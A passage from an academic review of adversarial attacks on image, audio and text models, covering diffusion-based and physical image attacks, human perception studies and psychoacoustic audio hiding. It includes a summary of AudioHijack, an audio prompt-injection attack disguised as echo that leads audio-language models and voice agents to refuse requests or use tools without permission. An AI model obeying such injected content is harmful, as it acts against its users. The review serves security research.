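p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′)

The first factor is high for images that the victim model labels wrongly, and the second, p_dis, is high for images that resemble the original. If squared ℓ2 distance measures the resemblance, p_dis is a bell curve centred on the original. All changes with the same ℓ2 norm are then equally improbable, whether they are random noise or a one-pixel shift of a fence. AdvPP replaces the bell curve with a diffusion model fine-tuned on the original photograph alone, which makes other plausible versions of the scene probable, but not noise.

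At each denoising step, AdvPP estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss for that estimate, and shifts the step slightly in the direction that misleads the classifier. A constant, c, controls the size of the shift. Increasing c from 5 to 20 raised the attack's success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from 84.5% to 91.3%. The main drawback is the fine-tuning, which the attacker has to repeat for every image.

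DiffAttack, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, leaves the generator as it is and optimises the latent. It first runs Stable Diffusion in reverse for 5 of its 20 steps, which turns the photograph into a slightly noisy latent. It then adjusts that latent 30 times with three aims:

- to raise the classifier's loss;
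- to spread the diffusion model's attention evenly over the picture, and so away from the labelled object, in the hope that a change that confuses one model will confuse others;
- to keep the self-attention maps, which capture the picture's structure, close to those of the original.

Reversing fewer steps kept the altered images much closer to real photographs. Chen and colleagues measured this with FID, a score of how far a set of images departs from real photographs, where lower is better. Before they added the other safeguards, FID was 97.9 with ten reversed steps and 66.7 with five, compared with 57.8 for unaltered images.

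ACA, from *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, assumes that a generator can map natural images onto a low-dimensional surface, or *manifold*. The attack finds the photograph's position on this surface and moves along it in a direction that misleads the classifier. ACA also has a budget, but as Fazlija and colleagues point out, it limits movement in the latent, and the decoded pixels can change by any amount. They also found that ACA often produced entirely new pictures that only vaguely resembled the input. Staying on the manifold may keep an image looking like a photograph, but it doesn't ensure that the original label still applies.

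Later attacks differ mainly in where they intervene. *ScoreAdv* (2025) adds a perturbation at every denoising step, while *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) does so only in the last ten. *Latent Transfer Attack* optimises the image's compressed representation, which Stable Diffusion's autoencoder decodes back into an image.

### Objects in front of a camera

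An attacker who can't edit the image file can still change what the camera records. Printing and photographing a pattern alters its colours, so a change of one or two grey levels would probably not survive. A physical pattern therefore has to be bold, and the attacker can at best make it look harmless.

AdvCam, which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2020, disguises the perturbation with style transfer, a technique that redraws one image in the style of another. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that appears rusty. A driver can see the rust and still read the sign, so the change is valid and perhaps unsuspicious, but not imperceptible. Similarly, Xu and colleagues (2020) designed a T-shirt to hide its wearer from software that detects people, and loud prints are common on T-shirts. Whether a change looks ordinary depends largely on the setting, since rust that suits an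 old sign on a country road would look odd on a new one.

An ℓp budget is poorly suited to these attacks because they change a small area by a large amount. Suppose a sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels of the photograph, about 5% of it, and changes each value there by 0.5. The ℓ2 norm of the change is then about 43, against a maximum of 12 under the usual budget, even though 95% of the picture is unchanged.

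The pattern must also work from different distances and angles and in different light. Attackers commonly handle this by averaging the loss over many random transformations of the image, a technique called *expectation over transformations*. *Latent Transfer Attack* uses the same technique for purely digital images. Random transformations only roughly imitate a street or a moving body, so a high success rate on edited photographs is weak evidence that the printed object will work.

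### Why defences against small changes may not help

Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 changes each value in a training image by at most 8 grey levels. The fence changed by 204 levels along its edges. A model may handle such an image well, but this training doesn't specifically prepare it to. A certificate has the same limitation. It covers changes only up to a stated size, so it remains true even if the model fails on an image whose recolouring exceeds that size.

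The clearest failure, and one of the earliest, came when Hosseini and Poovendran tried their colour shifts on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. Results on larger images are more mixed. Fazlija and colleagues ran six attacks on a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

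| Attack | What it adjusts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | Colour mapping for the whole image | 92.2% |
| DiffAttack | Latent of a diffusion model | 45.2% |
| ACA | Latent of a diffusion model | 42.8% |
| cAdv | Hints to a colouring network | 30.8% |
| SemanticAdv | One hue shift and one saturation shift | 14.2% |
| AdvPP | Each denoising step | 8.1% |

The robust model resisted AdvPP well, although the attack had succeeded about 90% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50. Fazlija's group used the settings from the original papers, which suited undefended models. Stronger settings might have raised the lower success rates, but they would probably also have made the changes easier to see, and raters already noticed the changes from all six attacks, as a later section describes.

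Whether ℓ∞ training helps seems to depend partly on the kind of change. Bhattad and colleagues computed examples on one network and tried them on two versions of another, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The best version of cAdv fooled the ordinary network 17.4% of the time and the trained one 19.4%, so the training gave no protection. For the strongest version of tAdv, the rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9%. cAdv's changes are smooth, while tAdv's contain fine detail, as ordinary pixel perturbations do.

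Some of the reported advantages over pixel attacks are smaller than they look. Xiao and colleagues report that stAdv succeeded 31.6% of the time against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 14–15% for two pixel attacks. But the white-box pixel attack by Mądry and colleagues had cut a comparable network's accuracy from 87% to 46%. The pixel attacks in the stAdv comparison were probably weaker because Xiao's group computed the examples on the undefended network. If so, the result shows that stAdv's examples transfer better, not that stAdv beats an ℓ∞ attack computed on the defended network itself. Similarly, Natural Color Fool's average success rate of 48.1% against eleven defences includes images that the defended models would have misclassified anyway, since their average error rate on unaltered images was 16%.

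Defences that clean an image before classifying it mostly target fine noise, and a recoloured image has little of it. Yuan and colleagues found that some of these defences made attacks more successful. The recolouring attack Natural Color Fool fooled an unprotected VGG-19 57.7% of the time, and 73.5% when a compression-based defence called ComDefend processed the images first. The cleaning left the false colours in place and damaged genuine detail. It also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 11.4% to 28.2%.

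A defender who knows which change to expect can train on it. When Hosseini and Poovendran added randomly colour-shifted images to VGG16's training data, the network's accuracy under their attack rose from 5.7% to 69.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.6% to 89.9%. They expected it to remain vulnerable to other kinds of change. Training on every known attack could also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which Zhang and colleagues warn typically falls when the training data differs too much from them.

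## Do people notice these changes when they are tested?

Papers that introduce unrestricted attacks usually call their images realistic, but only some asked people to judge them. Xiao and colleagues did so for stAdv, which moves pixels. They showed 93 online workers an altered photograph beside its original for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. Workers chose the altered one in 47.01% of 2,740 trials. Guessing would give 50%, so Xiao's group concluded that the images were almost indistinguishable from natural ones.

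Bhattad and colleagues followed much the same procedure with 598 workers and three seconds per pair. Workers chose the altered image in 47.6% of trials for the best-looking version of the recolouring attack cAdv, and in 43.3% for the best-looking version of the texture attack tAdv. The rate fell to 42.7% for the worst-looking version of cAdv, which protects only one colour cluster, and to 40.6% for the worst-looking version of tAdv.

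Workers can score just below 50% even if they notice the altered image fairly often. If they recognise it in a share r of trials and guess in the rest, they wrongly choose it in (1 − r)/2 of all trials. On that assumption, workers recognised the stAdv image in about 6% of trials, the best tAdv image in 13% and the worst in 19%. An average also can't show whether workers spotted any of the images occasionally or a few bad ones reliably.

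People may score 50% when asked which of two pictures is the original, even if they can see that the pictures differ. If a photograph of a red car appears beside a copy in which the car is green, viewers can see the difference but have to guess which is the original. A question about realism therefore tests whether a change looks suspicious more than whether people can see it.

Another problem with the cAdv and tAdv study is that many altered images seem to have appeared beside photographs other than their own originals. For each attack, Bhattad's group lists 200 altered images but 600 different pairs. The results by subject also suggest such mixing. For one version of cAdv, workers preferred the altered picture 65% of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and 30% of the time when it showed a photocopier. For an ordinary pixel attack, the figures were 75% and 27%. If people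 were partly choosing ducks over photocopiers, their choices are weaker evidence about the alterations, and the averages move towards 50% for reasons unrelated to how well the attack is hidden.

But the workers did respond to some changes. When Bhattad's group let the pixel attack make larger changes, so that the largest change in an image averaged 0.35 of the full range, the attack's score fell from about 50% to 33%. The version of cAdv with four protected clusters scored 47.3%, even though its largest change averaged 0.45. Whatever the exact percentages mean, workers objected much more to large noise than to large but smooth changes of colour.

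### Why a missing difference proves little

Neither paper tested whether its percentage differed from 50%. Such a test would not have shown that the images passed, because a small study can miss a large difference. Suppose that 20 people each see one pair and 8 of them choose the altered image. The result is not significant, since guessing would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. But the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 64%. If the true rate were 19%, people would be recognising the altered image in 62% of trials and guessing in the rest.

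A large study has the opposite problem, because it can detect very small differences. If the 2,740 choices in the stAdv study were independent, 47.01% is about three standard errors below 50%. That difference would be statistically significant, but it may be too small to matter to an attacker.

An equivalence test deals with both problems. The researcher first decides how large a difference would still be negligible, called the *margin*, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. The usual procedure is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. With Δ for the true difference and m for the margin, the researcher must reject both of these hypotheses:

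- Δ is greater than m.
- Δ is less than −m.

At the usual 5% significance level, an attack passes this test if the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −m and m. A small study has a wide interval and fails, so an attack no longer benefits from too little data. For stAdv, the 90% interval for the workers' choices is roughly 45.4% to 48.6%, again assuming independence. The attack would pass with a margin of five percentage points and fail with a margin of three. Researchers should therefore justify the margin and set it before they look at the result.

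### Six attacks and 346 raters

Fazlija and colleagues built their framework, *SCOOTER*, around this test. They applied it to the six unrestricted attacks whose success rates against a robust ResNet-50 are in the previous section. Each of the 346 participants rated 100 photographs, one at a time and without a time limit, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Half of the photographs were untouched, and one of the attacks had modified the other half. The photographs were selected at random, so on average a participant saw both versions of only about one photograph.

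The team invited 599 people, who all described themselves as fluent in English and not colour-blind. They then had to pass a colour vision test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. During the main task, the team used six extra images to check whether participants were paying attention.

Fazlija's group chose the margin of 0.2 rating points by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and measuring how much the average rating of untouched photographs varied. In the most variable experiment, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around an average of 0.92. A gap of 0.2 is therefore about what chance could produce between two groups looking at real photographs. This justifies the margin statistically but doesn't show how large a gap would matter in practice.

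With these results, a much more generous margin would have led to the same verdict:

| Attack | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, untouched | Gap | Success against the model | Altered images GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8.1% | 29% |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 42.8% | 61% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14.2% | 89% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45.2% | 89% |
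| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 30.8% | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92.2% | 95% |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. A small study can fail this test for lack of data, so failure alone doesn't prove that people noticed the changes. But these data strongly support a real difference, because even the smallest gap was more than five times the margin, and the p-values for the hypothesis that the gap exceeded 0.2 were almost 1.

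AdvPP's images came closest to passing as unaltered, with an average rating between "unsure" and "probably modified". People also doubted genuine photographs more in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, where untouched images averaged 0.59 and 0.72, than in the other four, where they averaged 0.92 to 1.03, although all the photographs came from the same collection. Participants in those two experiments spent more than eight seconds on each image, compared with about six in the others. When alterations are subtle, people apparently look harder and suspect unaltered images too.

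More sophisticated attacks did not always produce better-looking images. SemanticAdv, which only shifts an image's hue and saturation, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because participants saw only images that had fooled the model. SemanticAdv succeeded on 422 of the 2,966 photographs and Natural Color Fool on more than 2,700. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest photographs may need smaller changes.

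Fazlija's group found no link between how well an attack fooled the model and how well it fooled people, but the table suggests a trade-off. Ranking the attacks by success rate and by gap gives two rankings with a correlation of 0.71, so the more successful attacks tended to be more visible. Six attacks are too few to be sure, but the attack that nearly always fooled the model was the easiest to see, and the best-hidden one rarely worked.

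In a seventh experiment, the team found the same pattern with GA-DMI-FSA, a transfer attack designed to change each image as little as possible. The altered images averaged −0.52 and the untouched ones 0.49, a gap of 1.01. The attack also failed the equivalence test, and only 108 of its 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled the robust model.

### Can software stand in for human raters?

A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tried cheaper substitutes. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, a written version of the participants' guidelines and asked it to rate every image on the same scale. Rating a full set of nearly 3,000 images this way would cost about $5.

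GPT-4o gave positive ratings, meaning "real", to 96% of untouched photographs and negative ratings to about 90% or more of the images from four attacks. It did much worse on the two attacks that people also found hardest, flagging 61% of ACA's images and only 29% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, while people's was −0.52. A developer who relied on GPT-4o would therefore have approved AdvPP, the attack for which human raters were most needed. Newer models may do better, but the experiment didn't include any.

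The automatic quality scores did worse. Fazlija's group combined eight of them into one ranking, which put Natural Color Fool, the attack most visible to people, first, AdvPP second to last, and ACA last. One of the eight was a version of the Fréchet distance, the kind of measure behind the FID scores that DiffAttack's developers reported. Lower is supposed to be better on this measure, and Natural Color Fool scored 147 while AdvPP scored 1,865.

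Part of that reversal may come from differences in the number of images, because the Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small samples. The calculation used more than 2,700 images for Natural Color Fool but only 241 for AdvPP, and across the six attacks the distance mostly rises as the number of images falls. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence against these scores than it appears, but it also shows that a developer could easily misread them.

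Scores that compare each altered image with its original avoid this problem, but they also agreed poorly with human ratings. Fazlija's group checked 15 of them, including SSIM and LPIPS. The best was TOPIQ, a neural network trained to judge image quality. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. The low correlations are partly due to the human data. The Natural Color Fool images that people rated had fewer than two ratings each on average, too few for a stable score. But AdvPP's images had about ten each, and the correlation was still only 0.10.

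### How hard the test was

The results from *SCOOTER* differ greatly from the near-50% scores in the attack papers, most of all for cAdv. Fazlija's group used the settings that Bhattad and colleagues recommended, with 50 colour hints and four protected clusters. Images made with these settings scored 47.3% in the original study, but the new raters gave them an average of −1.67.

The victim model probably explains much of this. Bhattad's group attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, while Fazlija's group attacked an adversarially trained one, which may have forced cAdv to make stronger colour changes. For each class, Fazlija's group started from the images that the robust model classified most confidently, which are presumably the hardest to turn into errors. They also removed photographs with watermarks, filters or visible noise, so the untouched images looked cleaner than those in an ordinary collection.

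To check whether the result depended on the one robust model they had attacked, Fazlija's group tried the altered images on four ordinary classifiers. How natural an image looked to people was almost unrelated to how many of the four it fooled, which the group took as a sign that the result was not specific to the robust model. But the images had already been computed against that model, so the check can't show how natural they would have looked if the attacks had only needed to fool an ordinary classifier.

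The participants were also more alert than most people are when they look at photographs online. The study's advertised title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and the instructions included examples of odd colours, sharpened edges and noise. Half of the images were altered, and participants could join a leaderboard for correct answers.

Participants had to count any edit as "modified", even a social media filter. A photograph with an odd tint might therefore score −2 even though the same person would scroll past it without suspecting an attack. So all six attacks failed to look unedited, but some of their images might still pass as harmlessly edited. The study also didn't ask what the images showed, so it is unclear whether they were all valid. Some of ACA's may not have been, since they often resembled the originals only vaguely.

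### How large can a pixel change be?

These studies concern attacks without a pixel budget. For attacks with one, the simpler question is how large ε can be before people notice. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge photographs of birds, each 224 by 224 pixels. Participants first saw two perturbed examples, one at 8/255 and one at 1/255, each shown with an unperturbed image. They then judged 50 images one at a time. These were ten photographs in five versions each, one unperturbed and four with ε at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

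At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, people identified over 80% of the perturbed images. At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet, they still identified more than half. They did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, and Redgrave and Czajka describe the smallest perturbations as almost always missed. The low rates at 1/255 show that participants were judging what they saw. Someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have been right 80% of the time overall, because four fifths of the images were perturbed, but would have done equally well at every ε.

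These results fit the visibility thresholds for brightness described earlier. By the formula in *GreedyFool*, a change of 1 or 2 grey levels is too small to see on any background. A change of 4 exceeds the threshold only on mid-grey backgrounds, roughly levels 113 to 170, and a change of 8 exceeds it over most of the scale. Texture would hide larger changes, but bird photographs often have a smooth, blurred background where noise is easier to see.

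Survey participants probably noticed more than casual viewers would, because they knew exactly what kind of noise to look for and saw each bird five times, which let them compare a noisy version with a cleaner one from memory. The perturbations were also ordinary ones, and an attacker who placed them in detailed regions might be able to use a larger ε unnoticed. The survey therefore shows that the standard budgets aren't safely below what people can see, but it doesn't set a universal limit.

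Which of two defences counts as more robust can depend on whether the test uses small perturbations that people miss or larger ones that most people spot. Redgrave and Czajka trained a bird classifier with their own version of adversarial training, which leaves the most informative pixels unperturbed. When they selected those pixels automatically, the classifier had 50.1% robust accuracy at 1/255 and 1.7% at 8/255. A classifier trained with standard adversarial training had 30.8% and 5.7%.

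### What viewers had to do

The four studies differ in almost every choice of design, so their numbers can't go on a single scale.

| Study | What viewers saw | Viewing time | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Altered image beside its original | 2 seconds | Choose the more realistic |
| Bhattad and colleagues | Altered image beside an unaltered one | 3 seconds | Choose the realistic one |
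| Redgrave and Czajka | One image, with other versions of it before or after | No stated limit | Perturbed or not |
| Fazlija and colleagues | One image | No limit, 6 to 8 seconds on average | Rate from modified to real |

Showing two images side by side should help viewers notice changes, but a limit of two or three seconds removes much of that help because they can hardly compare the images in full in that time. What viewers are asked also matters. Göpfert and colleagues allowed five seconds and asked whether two images were identical, so noticing any difference was enough. Viewers who must choose the more realistic image also have to recognize which one was altered.

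The raters in *SCOOTER* noticed something unnatural in images from every attack, even though they saw only one image at a time, which should be harder than comparing two. Stronger alterations and clear instructions are more likely to explain their success than extra time, since participants who worked faster tended to do better. However, no study varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

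None of the four studies tested people who had no reason to be suspicious. Even the workers who chose between two images knew they were looking for the less realistic one. A study closer to everyday viewing would give people another task, such as describing the photographs, and ask only afterwards whether anything had looked odd. The existing figures measure how well people find alterations when they are looking for them, which is probably better than they would do otherwise.

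### Can a change affect people who overlook it?

People may also respond to a perturbation without recognising it as one. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 by showing people images too briefly for close inspection. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) includes that study as the first of its five experiments.

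Each of the study's 38 participants saw an image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast random patterns that cut short any further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". One was correct, and the other was the wrong label that the perturbation was designed to produce in a group of ten neural networks. For comparison, participants also saw images with the perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its strength but largely removes its effect on the networks.

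Participants' error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) when the perturbation was the right way up, a medium to large effect (Cohen's d of 0.66). But the perturbations went up to 32 grey levels, four times the usual limit, so it was the short display that kept people from examining them.

A simpler explanation for the errors is that a perturbation added to a picture of a dog may cover up the features that make it look like a dog, while the upside-down version covers other parts. With only two labels to choose from, a participant who couldn't make out the dog would sometimes answer "cat" without having seen anything cat-like. In a follow-up with unlimited time, 50 people still made errors on 13.5% of perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may come from features being covered up.

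### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled a set of strange images and asked them to guess its labels. Most of the images weren't altered photographs. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Each of 200 participants chose between AlexNet's label and a random one from the same set. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them picked it more often than chance.

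The task was fairly easy when the alternative label was random, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so Zhou and Firestone made it harder. When the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, which was "pretzel" for the blob, 91% of participants still beat chance, but people preferred AlexNet's first choice for only 71% of the images, down from 94% with random alternatives. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, 88% beat chance. Another group was asked "What is this?" with no mention of a machine, and 90% of them beat chance, so the agreement didn't depend on people trying to imitate a computer.

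In one experiment, participants saw images of handwritten digits after an attack had changed up to 14% of the pixels in each digit to make a network misread it. When asked to guess the network's wrong answer, 89% of participants did better than chance. But they had to set aside the digit they saw themselves, so the experiment shows that people can find traces of another digit when they look for them, not that traces they overlook mislead them.

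According to Veerabadran and colleagues, Dujmović and colleagues replied in 2020 that the agreement is weak and depends on the experimenter's choice of images and design. This objection is easier to understand given that Zhou and Firestone count a participant as agreeing with the machine if they do so more often than chance, even by a little. With 48 labels, chance is only about 2%, so a person could beat it and still disagree with AlexNet on most images. The experiments establish that the machine's answers aren't wholly alien to people, but not that people and machines classify these images in the same way.

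### A small push in the same direction

The remaining experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues are the most relevant to hidden perturbations. They used ε from 2 to 16 grey levels, a range that includes the usual budgets, and set no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and had to say which looked more like a given object. In one case, they saw two pictures of an omelette and had to choose the more cat-like one. Both pictures showed the same omelette, so any consistent preference must come from the perturbations.

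Three experiments, each with almost 400 participants, ruled out different explanations:

- In the first, one version was perturbed to look more like its true class to the networks and the other to look less like it. People favoured the first by about 3 to 5 percentage points over chance. However, the perturbation might simply have made one picture sharper.
- In the second, one version had a perturbation towards a new class, such as "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The preference was 5 to 7 points, but the unflipped version also looked more distorted.
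- In the third, one version had a perturbation towards one class and the other towards another, for example "sheep" and "chair". Some participants' questions concerned the first class and some the second. The preference was again 5 to 7 points.

The third experiment is the most convincing because people's choice of picture changed with the question. If they had just been choosing the sharper or less distorted picture, they would have chosen the same one whether the question was about sheep or chairs.

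The effect was small but reliable even at two grey levels, a size that people in the bird survey mostly failed to identify. In the third experiment, participants chose the picture that the perturbation favoured in 52% of trials at this size, while a neural network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so in 85.3%. If both otherwise guessed, the perturbation determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. Cohen's d was between 0.18 and 0.20 in all three experiments, which is conventionally a small effect, and averaging over hundreds of people made it detectable.

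It is less clear why people respond to these perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues argue that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. A simpler possibility is that the perturbations contain faint outlines of the target object. In the last experiment, the team compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from networks based on self-attention, which relates distant parts of an image to each other. People judged the self-attention version more like the target in about 60 to 63% of trials. Those perturbations also contained more edges, and people's preferences rose slightly with the difference in edge strength (correlation 0.16). The two explanations overlap, since an outline is a pattern that both people and networks can use.

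The perturbations also weren't typical of hidden attacks. Veerabadran's group computed them on several networks at once and made them withstand random rotation, scaling and shifting of the image. Both steps favour patterns that don't depend on the quirks of a single model, which are probably more meaningful to people. A perturbation made for one classifier might have no effect on human viewers.

Veerabadran's group worries that someone could exploit even a weak effect on a large scale, for instance to make a politician's photograph seem more or less trustworthy. They didn't test this, and their results give some reason to doubt it. The effect appeared when people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures whose subject didn't help them decide. When participants saw a single perturbed image and only had to say what it showed, they made few errors, even with a perturbation of 16 grey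 levels.

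## How are attacks hidden in sound and text?

A digital recording, like a digital image, is a list of numbers. Speech recognition systems typically take in 16,000 of them per second, and an attacker can change each one slightly. Applying the same limit to every change hides an attack less well in sound than in photographs, because noise that a loud vowel may mask is easy to hear in a pause. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner used such a limit in an attack that could make a recogniser transcribe a recording as any sentence they chose. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that listeners heard noise in 66% of recordings altered by this attack, compared with 19% of unaltered ones.

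### Hiding noise behind louder sounds

A loud tone makes quieter tones at nearby frequencies inaudible, just as a busy texture makes a faint pattern harder to see. This *masking* continues for a few hundred milliseconds after a loud sound, while the ear recovers, and a weaker effect occurs just before the sound starts. MP3 compression saves space by discarding the parts of a recording that masking makes inaudible. An attacker can use the same effect to hide a perturbation.

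Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their limits from MP3. Their method cuts a recording into short overlapping frames and splits each frame into frequencies. For every frame t and frequency k, it calculates a threshold H(t, k), the loudest sound that the recording would mask there. If D(t, k) is the level of the perturbation, the remaining headroom is

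Φ(t, k) = H(t, k) − D(t, k)

All three are in decibels (dB), a scale on which an increase of 10 means ten times the power. At each step, the attack multiplies the gradient by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with the headroom. Where the perturbation has no headroom left, the factor is 0 and the attack adds nothing more.

Strict thresholds left the attack too little room, so Schönherr's group added a tolerance to the headroom. They then counted how many words of the target sentence were wrong in the output of Kaldi, the open-source recogniser they attacked. After 500 steps on speech, the error rate was 2% without thresholds, 11% with a tolerance of 40 dB and 36% with 20 dB. With no tolerance it exceeded 100%, which is possible because extra words also count as errors. Lower tolerances made the noise less audible, however. By the group's measure, the noise exceeded the thresholds by an average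 of 10.1 dB when the attack ignored them, and by 6.5, 5.5 and 3.1 dB with tolerances of 40, 20 and 0 dB. With up to 5,000 steps and a tolerance of 40 dB, the attack succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts on speech.

Qin and colleagues made the threshold part of the loss. For a recording x, a perturbation δ and a target sentence y, their attack minimises

ℓ_net(f(x + δ), y) + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ)

The term ℓ_net falls as the recogniser f comes closer to transcribing y. The term ℓ_θ measures how far the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold θ, averaged over K frequencies:

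ℓ_θ(x, δ) = (1/K) · Σₖ max(p_δ(k) − θₓ(k), 0)

Here p_δ(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k. If the threshold at that frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation at 37 dB adds no penalty and one at 46 dB adds a penalty of 6. Even a fairly strong perturbation therefore adds no penalty if the recording masks it.

Minimising both terms from the start was difficult, so the attack first looks for a small perturbation, within an ordinary ℓ∞ limit, that produces the target sentence. It then drops that limit and pushes the perturbation below the thresholds, increasing α while the attack succeeds and reducing it after failures. Qin's group tried this on 1,000 recordings, and the recogniser Lingvo transcribed every one as the target sentence.

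### What listeners heard

Schönherr's group asked 22 people to transcribe original and attacked recordings. The listeners got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the attacked versions, and nobody made out a hidden sentence. The attacks therefore barely affected how well people understood the speech, but the added noise was often audible. In a second test, 27 listeners rated several versions of each clip against the original and usually scored the original higher. Only one clip, of twittering birds, often scored about as well as its original.

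Qin and colleagues asked three questions to distinguish an unsuspicious change from an imperceptible one. They also tested a version of the attack meant to still work when played through a loudspeaker.

| Listeners' response | No attack | Masked attack | Masked attack built for rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% (6% in the room study) | 23% | 83% |
| Picked the original from a pair | 50% by guessing | 66% | 89% |
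| Called the two clips in a pair different | 15% | 24% | 71% |

Without the original for comparison, listeners reported noise in the masked attack almost as rarely as in clean recordings. The difference was not significant, but a study with about 26 listeners per question could easily have missed a modest one. The attack was easier to detect when listeners could compare it with the original. They chose correctly in 66% of pairs, so if they guessed whenever they were unsure, they recognised the original in about a third.

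The last column shows the trade-offs of adapting the attack to simulated rooms. Echoes change a recording before it reaches a microphone, and the ordinary masked attack failed every time in these simulations. Qin's group therefore averaged the loss over many random rooms, a technique attackers also use for printed patterns. The new version succeeded about half the time, but most listeners heard the noise. The group did not get it to work in real rooms.

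Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, set stricter limits. They attacked models that remove background noise from speech, for instance in video calls, and made them output gibberish. Listeners in earlier studies had heard noise that the thresholds were supposed to hide, so the team lowered the thresholds by 12 dB, which allows about a sixteenth of the noise power. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then compared 12 pairs of clips and told the attacked clip from the original 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

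That result was not significant, but Schwarzer's group acknowledge that a less conservative test might have found a difference. The study is too small to show that the noise was inaudible, but it suggests that even trained listeners often missed it. The attack needed full access to the model and worked best when computed for a single known utterance. A perturbation computed on one model had little effect on another. For simulated rooms, the group had to relax the limit by 6 dB, which left a slight crackle.

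### Models that answer speech directly

Newer audio-language models respond to sound without first converting it to text. An attacker can alter a recording, such as a piece of music or a meeting, that someone else will later give to such a model. The attacker doesn't know what that person will ask, so the perturbation has to work with many different questions.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested an attack of this kind, AudioHijack, on 13 models. They used it to induce behaviors ranging from refusing a request to using a tool without permission. Average success rates for the different behaviors were between 79% and 96% on questions not used to construct the attack. One model, SpeechGPT, was more resistant, with success rates of 15–42%. Recordings computed on open models also worked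 against three commercial voice agents, with success rates from 14% to 98% depending on the agent and the behavior.

A perturbation of fixed length is less effective in a longer recording. When Chen's group altered only 15 seconds, the attack succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

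AudioHijack disguises its perturbation as echo. It passes the recording through a filter that mixes each moment with earlier ones, as reflections in a room do, and adjusts the filter until the model gives the response the attacker chose. Chen's group decided against psychoacoustic hiding, which uses noise that people can't hear, because simple filtering can remove that noise.

The AudioHijack paper describes its altered audio as imperceptible, but no one listened to it in a controlled test. The claim is based on signal measurements, such as a perturbation about 29 dB weaker than the recording, or roughly one eight-hundredth of its power. These measurements compared the altered audio with a copy of the original that had ordinary reverberation added, so the reverberation itself didn't count as a change. Someone who had the original without the added reverberation might well notice that the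 altered version seemed to come from a different room. The attack may not arouse suspicion, since people hear echo all the time, but the evidence doesn't show that it is imperceptible.

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) used a less strict test, checking only that five listeners could still make out the harmless phrase in its altered clips.

### Swapping words and letters

Even the smallest change to a word produces a different string of letters, so text has no equivalent of an imperceptible change such as making a pixel one grey level lighter. An attacker who changes the wording has to rely on readers accepting it.

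A typical word-substitution attack starts by deleting each word in turn to see how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. It then takes the most influential word, tries a list of replacements and keeps the one that lowers confidence most. If the label hasn't changed, it moves on to the next word. To find replacements, the attack uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words in such a way that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. It compares two lists, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

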